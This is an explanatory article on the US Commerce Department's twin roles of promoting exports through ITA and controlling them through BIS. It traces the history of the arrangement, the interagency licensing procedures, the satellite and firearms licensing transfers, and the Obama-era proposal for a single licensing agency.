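# The Commerce Department's double role: promoting US exports and controlling them

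## How one department came to promote exports and restrict them

The United States Department of Commerce helps American companies sell abroad and decides which sensitive goods they need government permission to export. Its International Trade Administration (ITA) does most of the promotion. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Examples include machine tools, encryption software and the advanced chips that train artificial intelligence. A company needs an export licence from BIS to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence or refuse it.

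Critics call this a dual mandate, meaning that one department has two tasks that can conflict. Since at least the early 1980s they have argued that it biases licensing towards industry, and they have proposed moving licensing to another department or an independent agency. Defenders of the arrangement reply that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy already share the decisions, that presidents set the policy whoever issues the licences, and that any other department or agency would have a bias of its own. The dispute began over sales to the Soviet bloc and is now largely about China and AI chips.

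### Two agencies under one Secretary

ITA's task is to raise exports. Its Global Markets unit runs offices across the United States and posts in foreign commercial centres, according to the Commerce Department's *International Trade Administration* (2025), the standing order on the agency's structure. Their staff advise American firms, gather market intelligence, introduce the firms to buyers and organise trade missions and other events. The head of the unit also directs the US and Foreign Commercial Service, the corps of commercial officers abroad. The unit's Advocacy Center coordinates US government support for American companies bidding for foreign government contracts.

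BIS is a regulator with fewer than 600 funded positions in 2024. It issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which exports need a licence, and reviews licence applications. It also checks foreign buyers before and after shipment, keeps lists of risky customers, teaches exporters the rules and investigates violations, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices* states that its special agents can make arrests, carry out search warrants and seize outbound goods. The bureau's mission includes advancing the country's economic objectives and its lead in strategic technology. But finding customers for American companies is ITA's job, so it is inaccurate to criticise BIS as the sales office.

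Each agency has its own Under Secretary, and both Under Secretaries answer to the Secretary of Commerce. Below the Secretary, the 2025 order has ITA's head of Global Markets coordinate with the BIS Under Secretary on "export administration matters and defense trade advocacy". The Commerce Department's 2012 order, *Bureau of Industry and Security*, made the deputy head of BIS the main liaison to the Commercial Service for the bureau's programmes at home and abroad. Some of this is routine coordination between two agencies that both work overseas, but advocacy for defence sales also brings the head of the licensing bureau into conversations about winning orders.

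### From the 1949 act to the present law

Commerce was both promoting and controlling exports before the Cold War. Its Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce, set up in 1912 to develop markets, took on a programme of defence needs and export controls in 1941, according to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*. The Export Control Act of 1949 introduced lasting peacetime controls on dual-use goods, when the United States had a near-monopoly on advanced technology and wanted to keep that technology from the Soviet bloc. Congress gave the President broad power over the controls, and presidents delegated nearly all of it to Commerce, according to *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal. Congress loosened the controls in 1969, in hope of détente, and again in 1979, after exporters complained that the earlier reform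 had not loosened them much. The 1979 act emphasised exporters' needs in its declaration of policy and made it easier for companies to advise on the controls through technical committees.

In January 1980 a reorganisation of the government's trade work put export promotion and control into a single agency, the new ITA. *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that ITA spent as much as 90 per cent of its resources on promotion, and that the most senior official who worked only on export controls was a deputy assistant secretary. Senator Jake Garn and eighteen colleagues had already introduced a bill for an independent Office of Strategic Trade in February 1983, according to a Senate committee report in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* file. Opponents feared that such an agency would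 become a tool of the Defense Department. Heritage answered that the agency's first staff would come from Commerce, so any leftover loyalty would be to Commerce.

Congress took a milder course, which the Heritage Foundation had offered as a partial remedy. *Public Law 99-64* (1985) created an Under Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, with two assistant secretaries, from October 1986. On 1 October 1987, Commerce moved licensing from the International Trade Administration to a new Bureau of Export Administration. Export control now had its own staff and the same rank as export promotion, under the same Secretary.

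The other remedy of those years was to make the Defense Department a counterweight to Commerce. The Senate wanted to let Defense review high-technology exports to friendly countries, from which goods could leak to the Soviet bloc, but the House refused. President Reagan ordered the review himself, and Congress did not address the question in the 1985 act. In *Export Controls*, the law professor Jere Morehead blamed the continuing leaks mainly on the division of the work among Commerce, State and Defense, and called for a single independent agency. His diagnosis differs from conflict of interest because he saw the extra reviewers as part of the problem, but it leads to a similar cure.

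Exports to Iraq drew wide attention to the charge against Commerce. Between 1985 and 1990, before and after the separation from ITA, the department approved licences for $1.5 billion in dual-use exports to Iraq, according to GAO's *Iraq* (1994). Goods worth about $500 million actually shipped, The New York Times reported. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, described a massive breakdown of export controls and contended that Commerce had approved some sales without consulting Defense, State or Energy as federal rules required. The department's inspector general then found alterations to 68 of the 771 licences on a list that Commerce had given to a House subcommittee, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Yet the government had also refused 362 applications, worth $469 million, according to the Los Angeles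 Times (1991), and an official told reporters that the approved sales were legal and reflected US foreign policy. GAO's findings support much of that account. National security controls did not constrain dual-use sales to Iraq, and few foreign policy controls applied until August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait. A lenient policy set above Commerce could therefore explain most of the licences as well as bias within the department could, but it does not explain the alleged failures to consult or the altered list.

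In 2002 Commerce renamed the bureau the Bureau of Industry and Security to reflect the breadth of its work. Its head, Kenneth Juster, listed "defense trade advocacy" among its services, alongside licensing and enforcement, in a statement that appears in FreightWaves' *U.S. Commerce Department Renames BXA*. The bureau now operates under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The act's opening statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. Congress had used the same formula in the 1979 act, shortly before ITA was created.

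ECRA also treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. It links that leadership to companies' competitiveness in world markets and requires the government to keep evaluating how the controls affect both. The same statement lists military purposes, including stopping the spread of weapons and preserving the country's military superiority, and it allows the powers to be used only to further all its objectives together. An official who considers lost sales before imposing a control is therefore following the law, but the statute does not specify how much weight those sales should have against a military risk.

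### Who decides what

An application for a licence goes first to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers processing, BIS has nine days to approve the application, return it, refer it to other departments or give notice that it intends to deny it. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each may waive review of the types that do not concern it. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. To recommend denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it sends no such recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

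When the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees. It must be resolved or reach the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on things such as checks on the buyer.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Who can appeal, within 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, after considering the departments' recommendations | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations | Any disagreeing department, through a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting as one |
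| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote; a Commerce assistant secretary chairs | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote; the Secretary of Commerce chairs | 11 days | The head of a dissenting department |
| President | The President | No limit in the rule | No further appeal |

Commerce holds the chair at every stage below the President, but other departments can outvote it from the Advisory Committee upwards. Its advantage is on the Operating Committee, which takes no binding vote. The chair's decision there stands unless a senior official from another department appeals in writing within five days. A department that objects to many licences must appeal each one separately, and only its head can take a case beyond the Advisory Committee. Critics can fairly say that this default favours Commerce, although defenders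 of the system are also fair in saying that no department has to accept a dangerous licence without a hearing.

The check also depends on what the reviewers know. GAO found in 2025 that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which was held in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or inconsistent with standard provisions, and Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult first. Neither practice proves a commercial motive, but both weaken the outside review on which the defence of the present system relies.

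A committee makes Entity List decisions from the start. The list, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign companies and persons to whom exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee consists of Commerce, as chair, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. Any member may propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait.

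Commerce alone cannot keep a company off the list if most of the other departments want it on, and it cannot take a company off over another department's objection at that level. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee, then to the Review Board and the President. Because the Advisory Committee and the Review Board decide by majority, a department that blocks a removal alone may still be overruled on appeal. After the final decision, BIS drafts the amendment that puts the change into force. The supplement sets a deadline for the committee's vote but none for the drafting.

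Commerce has more freedom in writing the general rules, such as those that determine which chips need a licence. The 1985 act required it to submit certain national security regulations to Defense and State for review, but stated expressly that neither had to agree. Changes to the EAR now go through a regular review among the departments, and even a proposal from the End-User Review Committee for a change outside the lists is only a recommendation. Commerce still drafts the text that the others comment on. A rule can matter more than any single licence, because the reviewing departments may never see a product that falls outside it.

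### The charge, and how a conflict could work

Theodore Thau, a former senior official in Commerce's export control office, made the case against the department to the Senate Banking Committee in 1983 through three questions, which the Heritage Foundation reprinted. He asked whether the duty to promote trade conflicted with the duty to control it, whether the conflict was serious enough to keep Commerce from doing the control work properly, and whether a new independent agency was the right remedy. He answered yes to all three. Later proposals to move BIS, wherever they would put it, depend on much the same premises: Commerce has a stake in sales, that stake changes BIS's decisions, and another agency would make better ones. It is possible to accept the first premise and reject the other two.

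The department's stake in exports is hard to deny, given the International Trade Administration's work and its place in the department, but officials have disputed that this stake does harm. In a 2001 speech, the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau of Export Administration rejected the idea that protecting national security and promoting trade are incompatible. That may be true of most exports, which threaten nobody, but the criticism concerns the smaller number of sales that bring revenue to an American company and some military benefit to a rival.

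Cases where Commerce disagreed with departments that had no duty to promote exports are better evidence that its stake in exports changes its decisions than a list of generous licences, because a president or the State Department may have wanted the generosity. Heritage offered two possible examples from 1984. Commerce tightened the rules for distribution licences, which let a company make many shipments without applying for each, but eight months later issued a revised set that accommodated nearly every complaint from exporters. Also, a presidential directive to give Defense a larger part in reviewing exports to friendly countries went unimplemented until a second one followed, which Heritage attributed to resistance at Commerce. Heritage was arguing for tighter controls, and a regulator with no promotion duty may also retreat when industry objects to a draft. The delay over the directive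 is harder to explain that way, though a department may resist losing authority for reasons unrelated to exports.

Judging whether another agency would make better licensing decisions than Commerce requires evidence about the alternatives as well as about Commerce. Defense might refuse sales that do no harm, State might trade licences for diplomatic favours, and an independent agency might lack a voice in the Cabinet. Garn's bill tried to address this last concern by giving the agency's director a seat on the National Security Council.

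If Commerce's stake in exports does influence BIS, it could do so through the Secretary of Commerce, who chairs both the committee that coordinates the government's export promotion and the Export Administration Review Board. ECRA assigns the Secretary's functions under the act to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, as the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* section provides, but that official still answers to the Secretary. A Secretary who has promised an industry more sales can press the bureau directly or let its head know what decision would be welcome. Moving BIS out of Commerce would remove this route of influence, but the bureau would still answer to the President, who may also want the sales.

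The wording of the law may also bring economic concerns into export control decisions, and moving BIS would do little by itself to change that. A licensing office in the Defense Department would still have to consider the economy before imposing a control, unless Congress rewrote ECRA's statement of policy. Congress could also rewrite that statement without moving BIS.

The remaining channel is daily contact with exporters. BIS classifies products for companies within 14 days of a request and gives advisory opinions within 30. An applicant can appear before the Operating Committee, and has 20 days to respond when BIS intends to refuse a licence. The Commerce Department's 2012 order made one office responsible for both counselling exporters and drafting changes to the EAR. It told another to study what controls cost key industries and oversee the committees through which those industries advise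 the bureau. Officials who hear every week about lost orders may become more aware of the sales a refusal would block than of the risks of granting a licence. But they also learn from these companies what a product can do and whether a foreign rival already sells it, which they need to know to write a workable control. Any department that took over licensing would still have to talk to applicants.

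## Satellites and firearms: licensing moved between State and Commerce

Between 1996 and 2026 the US government moved export licensing for commercial satellites from the State Department to Commerce, back to State, and then partly to Commerce again. It also moved licensing for most firearms, and later for their sound suppressors, from State to Commerce. These transfers allow a rare comparison of how two departments handle the same goods, but the comparison is imperfect because each department works under its own law.

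State licenses military goods under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Nearly everything on its Munitions List needs a licence, and any firm that makes such goods must register and pay a yearly fee even if it exports nothing, according to a Congressional Research Service overview of export controls. The act also requires the executive branch to notify Congress before it licenses large arms sales. Commerce's rules depend more on the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and do not require exporters to register.

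### Satellites, rockets and the return to State

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-built satellites. The main danger was the engineering help that might accompany them, because China had developed its Long March rockets from ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in October 2003, the CIA compared 11 kinds of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles and judged six the same, four similar and only the warhead unique to missiles. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, sanctions barred these exports unless the President waived them. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects.

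Commerce already licensed some satellites before the Clinton administration transferred State's authority to it in November 1996. One was Apstar-2, built by Hughes Electronics and destroyed in January 1995 when the Long March rocket carrying it exploded. Hughes investigated the failure, and a Commerce licensing officer cleared its report for release to the Chinese launch company without consulting State or Defense. William Reinsch, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in 1998 that the report contained only information the original licence had authorised, and that Hughes had done the analysis without the Chinese company.

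Defense officials reviewed the documents later that year and rejected this account. They concluded that Hughes had worked closely with Chinese engineers for months and had pointed out serious flaws in their modelling of the forces on the rocket's nose cone. They considered this a defence service, which only State could license. The episode is the best evidence against Commerce in the satellite affair, because the departments with no duty to promote exports never had the chance to object. But the government did not specify that State licensed launch-failure analysis until it transferred satellite licensing in 1996, so the officer may have misread an unclear boundary.

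The second case began while State still had licensing authority. In February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Intelsat-708, a satellite built by Loral. The Chinese blamed a defective solder joint. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm this, and a Loral executive chaired a review by several satellite companies. The reviewers interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. They gave the Chinese a report before consulting State's licensing officials. Loral believed it needed no licence and never applied for one, so keeping satellites at State could not have prevented this.

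Experts disagreed about the damage. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which reviews export licences for the Defense Department, reportedly concluded in 1997 that the two companies had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles. CIA analysts found no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox found unanimously that both companies had broken the law and helped make Chinese rockets more reliable. Cox wrote in *Satellite Exports* in 2001 that only the companies had seriously questioned those findings. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and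 acknowledged the seriousness of the offences.

The choice of department had a more direct effect on monitoring. Three Hughes satellites were launched from China in 1995 and 1996 without Defense Department monitors, because the monitoring requirement came with State's licences and these satellites did not need a State licence. This gap could arise even if no one at Commerce favoured industry. After late 1996 the government required full monitoring of satellites that Commerce licensed, which closed the gap while Commerce kept its licensing authority. The head of DTSA knew of no transfer from the three launches that had helped China's missiles or military satellites. Monitoring also had limits. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who had monitored launches in China, told Congress that Hughes employees were often careless with sensitive information even when he was there.

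After the 1996 transfer, Commerce issued three licences for launches from China, all with the agreement of the other departments, according to Reinsch. The most disputed decision of the period was President Clinton's waiver of the sanctions for another Loral satellite in February 1998. The Justice Department had cautioned that a waiver could harm any prosecution of the company. Loral's chairman was a large donor to the Democratic Party, but a Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision. Waivers were the President's decision, whichever department issued the licence.

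Congress nevertheless returned satellite licensing to State in the defence authorisation act for 1999, with effect from 15 March that year. The same act required the President to certify, before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. Each new waiver for a satellite also needed a detailed justification covering 13 security and economic questions.

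Exporters had less assurance of a prompt answer from State than from Commerce, which had a 90-day limit. State had no general deadline until January 2008, when President George W. Bush directed it to decide within 60 days unless one of six national security exceptions applied, according to the Congressional Research Service overview. Critics had complained of delays and backlogs. Without a deadline, a manufacturer bidding against a European rival could not promise its customer a date, though the lack of a deadline does not show how long satellite licences took.

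Satellite makers blamed State's licensing for a fall in the American share of the world market. The size of the fall depends on the starting year, on whether share is measured by orders or revenue, and on whether it includes satellites built for the US government, which seldom buys from foreign firms. The cause is also uncertain. From September 2001, new sanctions over missile proliferation blocked satellite exports to China, and they would have done so even if Commerce had been in charge of licensing. Stronger foreign competitors could also have taken business from American firms under either department.

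By 2012 the Obama administration wanted to move some satellites back, as part of the export control reform it had begun with a review in August 2009. An official report urged Congress to let the President decide again which export control list satellites belonged on. It also asked Congress to authorize the Pentagon to monitor particular exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Star Fighters*. Congress restored the President's power, and Commerce now licenses some commercial satellites while State licenses others. The request for monitoring authority suggests officials had learned from the unmonitored launches of the 1990s.

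### Firearms after 2020

In March 2020 the Trump administration moved export licensing for most firearms from State to Commerce. The transfer covered nonautomatic and semiautomatic guns up to .50 calibre and their parts and ammunition, while fully automatic weapons stayed at State. The departments had proposed the change in May 2018 and completed it with paired rules, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*. The departments wanted to limit the Munitions List to goods that give a critical military or intelligence advantage or are inherently military, and they expected the change to reduce the burden on gun companies.

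A February 2025 GAO review of firearms exports compared the requirements before the transfer, after it, and after Commerce tightened its rules in May 2024.

| Requirement | State, before March 2020 | Commerce, from March 2020 | Commerce, from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and fees | Yes | No | No |
| Usual length of a licence | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Purchase order | Yes | No, unless requested | For certain countries |
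| Several end users on one licence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review by other departments | No | State and Defense | State and Defense |

Most of the changes in 2020 helped exporters, but the transfer also added a reviewer. The Defense Department had declined to review these applications when State handled them, and started reviewing them once they went to Commerce.

Export values are easier to compare before and after the move than licence counts, because one Commerce licence can cover several end users and a State licence only one. Exports rose by 7 per cent after inflation, from $960 million in the fiscal years 2017 to 2019 to $1.03 billion in 2021 to 2023. Exports to the 36 countries that State later judged to have a high risk of diversion or misuse rose by 60 per cent, from $63 million to $101 million, and sales to resellers in those countries rose by 72 per cent. Exports to Pakistan rose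 from $1.1 million to $16.6 million and those to Guatemala from $10.6 million to $22.9 million, while those to Paraguay fell from about $10 million to $6,000.

The overall increase is small enough to come from ordinary changes in demand. The growth in sales to resellers in risky countries is more troubling, and looser requirements on purchase orders and end users could have contributed to it. But GAO's comparison doesn't include similar goods that State continued to license, so it cannot separate the effect of the transfer from that of other changes in those years. The list of risky countries also dates from 2024, after State officials had noticed a rise in applications to sell expensive guns in poorer parts of Central and South America. Growing sales may have helped put some countries on the list.

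State was also partly responsible for what Commerce approved. In 2020 it waived its review of certain types of firearms application for 47 countries, seven of which were on its human rights bureau's 2023 list for extra scrutiny. Officials in the bureaus that would normally review such applications told GAO they did not know about the waivers. An official in another bureau described a couple of cases in which the bureau would have recommended refusal but missed the deadline. State sent Commerce its position without the bureau's objection, and Commerce approved the licences.

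### Promoting gun sales and checking the buyers

The International Trade Administration (ITA) helps gun companies as it helps other exporters. For a fee, its officers abroad introduce American firms to possible partners, who can include firearms distributors. They also recruit foreign buyers for US trade shows, including the Shooting, Hunting, and Outdoor Trade (SHOT) Show, where importers can place orders.

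Some of the same officers have checked buyers for BIS. The bureau prefers to use its own export control officers, who must have investigative experience or know the regulations, or to send special agents from the United States. But in October 2024 most of the Western Hemisphere and Africa had no export control officer, although the two regions accounted for 42 per cent of approved firearms applications in the fiscal years 2021 to 2023. When neither officers nor agents were available, BIS asked ITA or State staff at an embassy to do the check as a favour.

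GAO found that ITA officers made 14 such checks for firearms and related items in ten countries during those three years. Most took place before BIS decided on the licence. In 11 of the 14, the officer who made or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting SHOT Show delegates in that country. In two, the officer registered the buyers as delegates while completing the checks on them. Introducing a buyer to an American company counted towards ITA's performance targets, but an unfavourable check on the same buyer could stop the sale.

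The fourteen checks were only about 5 per cent of the total, and an officer with conflicting duties may still have checked honestly. Even so, those conflicting duties are a much more specific problem than a general suspicion that Commerce favours exports. BIS's own control officers could also face pressure. BIS formally lends them to ITA while they serve abroad, and one told GAO of feeling pressed by ITA to take part in an event that might look like a conflict of interest, but did not take part.

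BIS needed the favours because it was short of staff. Its officials had told GAO in 2018 that they expected the transfer to bring more work and knew about gun trafficking in Latin America. Yet Commerce did not ask for money for control officers in Central and South America until its 2025 budget request. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO's later review of the bureau's workforce. State relies mainly on embassy staff for its checks, so moving firearms licensing back to State would not by itself supply trained investigators.

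GAO recommended that Commerce deal with the staffing gaps and the conflicting duties, and Commerce agreed. Senator Ron Wyden then asked the department whether it would create posts for the two regions and when it would finish guidance for ITA officers who conduct checks. These steps could help Commerce separate export promotion from inspection while keeping its licensing authority.

### A pause, a tighter rule and a reversal

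The American gun used to assassinate an Ecuadorian presidential candidate in 2023 had been exported legally to Peru under a Commerce licence. On 27 October that year, Commerce paused new licences for sales of certain firearms and ammunition to non-government buyers. At the same time, according to a later department announcement, it stopped new export assistance for such sales in certain destinations. The department could halt both because one Secretary controlled licensing and promotion.

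The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) took effect at the end of May. Commerce would now refuse licences by default for non-government buyers in the 36 high-risk countries, unless the exporter could show that a sale posed no substantial risk. It revoked existing licences for such buyers from 1 July. It also shortened new licences to one year and required an import certificate wherever the buyer's country issued one. State supplied the method for choosing the countries, and its officials told GAO that their warnings about the rise in applications had contributed to the change. State's review worked much as defenders of the present system say it should, though only after several years of exports.

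The industry objected that the rule reached well beyond risky sales. NSSF (2024), the firearm industry's trade association, said the rule placed unnecessary controls on sporting shotguns and optical sights for close allies, including NATO countries. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo had told Congress that the restrictions would affect less than 10 per cent of gun exports. NSSF replied that her figure ignored the burden on other sales from new paperwork, shorter licences and narrower exceptions.

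On 29 September 2025, under the second Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew almost all of the rule it had written 17 months earlier. In *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule*, it announced a return to the requirements of the first Trump administration. Most pistols and rifles would still need a licence for every country, and BIS and the other departments would continue to screen applications. Everytown, which campaigns against gun violence, called the decision a "huge giveaway to the gun industry" in *Trump Administration Rescinds Department of Commerce Rule*. Several senators protested, and more than 80 organisations signed a statement against it, according to Amnesty International USA, one of the signatories.

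### Sound suppressors

In 2020 State kept sound suppressors on the Munitions List. Commenters pointed out that foreign companies already sold them widely, but State answered that a suppressor hides where a shot came from, which limits an enemy's ability to fire back. In July 2026 State reversed that judgement for suppressors used on nonautomatic and semiautomatic guns, and the change took effect on 20 November. Suppressors designed for fully automatic weapons remain on the list.

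In the new rule, the State Department (2026) cited suppressors' growing civilian use, their role in protecting hearing, the number of foreign manufacturers and the greater ease of making them. It also said that American industry would benefit from more access to foreign markets. The review followed an April 2025 executive order directing State to limit its list to the most sensitive and sophisticated technologies. State therefore weighed commercial benefit and gave up a control, even though it does not share Commerce's duty to promote exports.

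The Commerce Department (2026) expects about 200 more licence applications a year as a result. It will generally judge them case by case, but suppressors made only for shotguns can go to NATO members and nine other countries without a licence. Owners can also take suppressors abroad temporarily under some of the exceptions that already cover gun parts. In The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Applauds Trump Administration for Streamlining Suppressor Exports* (2026), the trade association welcomed the rules as completing the move begun in 2020. Smoking Gun's *Trump Admin Streamlines Silencer Exports* warned that the rules would reduce vetting and endanger civilians and soldiers overseas.

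The industry's case for Commerce is strongest for products that foreign buyers can easily get elsewhere. For these products, American firms lose sales because of registration fees and separate licences for each end user, but buyers still get the product. Critics would answer that a gun can do harm whether or not a rival would have sold it, and that State's requirements made exporters identify each buyer before shipment. Their argument is strongest for sales to resellers in countries with heavy trafficking. Commerce's 2024 rule addressed part of this concern without returning the guns to State, but a new administration quickly removed it.

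### Whether the department made the difference

The first Trump administration moved firearms to Commerce because it had already decided that they no longer needed military controls, and Congress returned satellites to State because it wanted stricter controls. Controls would therefore have loosened after a move to Commerce even if officials in both departments had thought alike.

Those officials also had to apply different laws. The arms export law limits the use of American weapons to purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and requires notice to Congress of large sales. The current law on dual-use goods allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy. If State's firearms staff had moved to Commerce when firearms licensing did in 2020, they would have had to apply the dual-use law and could no longer have required exporters to register.

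The changes within one department are more informative. Commerce tightened its firearms rules and then loosened them, and State refused to release suppressors and then released them. The firearms reversal followed a change of president, but both suppressor decisions came under Trump. Policy could therefore tighten or loosen while the same department issued the licences.

Two episodes still count against placing licensing beside promotion. In 1995 a Commerce officer cleared the Hughes report without consulting the other departments, which mattered whatever the officer's motive. Between 2021 and 2023 ITA officers checked buyers whom they were also recruiting for a trade show, a conflict that came directly from having promotion staff do a regulator's work. Moving BIS out of Commerce would make it less convenient to use ITA officers for such checks, but a new licensing agency without its own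 officers in Latin America or Africa might still have to ask for their help.

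## The 2010 plan for an independent licensing agency

In 2010 the Obama administration proposed moving export licensing from Commerce and State to a single licensing agency. In the 1980s the idea of an independent agency had appealed mainly to people who thought Commerce too lenient, but the Obama administration wanted faster, more consistent licensing and easier sales to allies. It carried out much of the wider plan but made no specific proposal for the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

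### Four reforms in three phases

Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the plan on 20 April 2010 in a speech to a business group, published as *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010). As a senior CIA official in the 1980s, he had been responsible for tracking prohibited transfers of American technology and found the list of controlled goods too long to monitor. He thought the government still tried to protect too much. It reviewed tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95 per cent of them. Even after approving the sale of an F-16 fighter, it could require separate licences for the plane's latches and wires.

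Gates also blamed the division of authority. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative* counted almost 130,000 licences in the previous year and three main licensing agencies, none of which saw the others' licences. These were Commerce, State and, for exports restricted under sanctions, the Treasury. A company could try one agency after another, or get approval from one and a refusal from another for the same order. Gates described a person who had knowingly exported, without a licence, a material used in the nose cones of nuclear missiles, and who escaped prosecution by producing conflicting rulings from two agencies.

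Allies also had complaints. A British C-17 transport plane sat disabled in Australia for hours because American law required the Australians to ask permission before repairing it, although the part it needed was available.

The plan had four parts: one control list, one licensing agency, one agency to coordinate enforcement, and one computer system. The list would have tiers, with the strictest controls on "crown jewels" such as stealth technology, and items would move to lower tiers as they became less sensitive. The licensing agency would handle both arms and dual-use items. Investigators would stay in their existing departments, but the enforcement agency would keep them from interfering with each other's work.

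The administration could do most of the first two phases itself. It would agree on criteria for the tiers, set up a joint enforcement centre, rewrite the two existing lists to match each other and connect the departments' computers. The third phase, in which it would merge the lists and create the two agencies, required legislation. Gates hoped President Obama could sign a law before the end of the year.

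Gates said in the speech that, in theory, Defense represented security, Commerce economic interests and State diplomacy, and each checked the others. He complained that in practice the arrangement produced confusion and quarrels over jurisdiction, but he did not accuse Commerce of favouring industry. The day before, a Pentagon official had told reporters that the plan was a matter of national security rather than of increasing exports, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2010). The official added that American companies were losing business because of the controls, which were also weakening the country's technology base. When a reporter remarked that this was a trade point, the official replied that it was not only about trade, because companies had to compete in the market to keep their lead in technology.

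Commercial interests therefore supported the plan from the start. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* reports that manufacturers' and aerospace associations welcomed it. The charge of bias came from Congress, where Representative Brad Sherman, who chaired a House subcommittee on trade and proliferation, wanted to put the new agency in the State Department as a midpoint between Defense and Commerce. WilmerHale's *Administration Unveils Proposal for Export Control Reform* quotes him as saying, "Defense says no more often, Commerce says yes too often."

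### The agency that Jones described

In April the administration had not decided where to put the agency. Officials were considering making it independent or placing it in an existing department, and had not ruled out Defense. They pointed out that Britain and Australia each already had a single licensing agency.

National Security Adviser James Jones announced the choice on 30 June. SpaceNews reported that the agency would be independent, under a board of Cabinet-level officials who reported to the President. The President would nominate its leaders and the Senate would confirm them. The Congressional Research Service expected the agency to take over licensing from BIS, State's arms export office and the Treasury's sanctions office. It would probably also impose civil penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department would keep their nuclear licensing, which involved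 few applications and few exporters.

Jones argued that no part of the government knew how many export licences it had granted or refused in total. BIS consulted other parts of the State Department but not its arms export office, and that office did not send its applications to BIS. One could approve a licence for an exporter while the other refused the same exporter a licence for the same destination. Putting both sets of files in one agency would address this directly, but so would letting each office see the other's records.

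At a hearing in May 2011, James Miller, a senior Defense official, explained how the agency would decide cases (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Export Controls, Arms Sales, and Reform*, 2011). Staff from the departments, including some of Defense's licence reviewers, would move to the agency and handle straightforward applications together. Defense would keep other experts. The departments would give their views on harder cases, such as a new technology or a buyer in a country on the margin of what policy allowed. The board, which would include the Secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce, would oversee the work and settle questions that needed new policy.

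This board would have governed the licensing staff, so Commerce would have lost control of ordinary decisions. The Export Administration Review Board, by contrast, only hears appeals.

### Objections in Congress

By the time of the hearing, Republicans had taken control of the House, and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee. She told the witnesses that nobody had made a compelling case for a "costly and perhaps unaccountable new Federal bureaucracy". She preferred small changes that everyone could agree on, beginning with a bill to ease controls on generic parts such as rivets and bolts. Many of the plan's examples concerned such parts. At the same hearing, Representative Donald Manzullo held up a cable from an Illinois manufacturer that counted as a military item but would not have been regulated if it had been a quarter of an inch shorter. Correcting that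 required a better list, which either department could have administered.

Miller said that the total number of staff would stay about the same or fall slightly. His estimate addressed the fear of a larger bureaucracy but did not cover the cost of moving people, files and legal powers out of three departments. In April 2010, Pentagon officials had said that they did not yet know what the agency would need, although they estimated that the computer system would cost about $20 million over its first several years.

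The plan was stronger on accountability. The Senate would confirm the agency's leaders, and Congress could question one body about all licences instead of questioning State and Commerce about their separate shares. A board of several Secretaries might still have made it unclear who was responsible, since each could have blamed the others for an unpopular decision.

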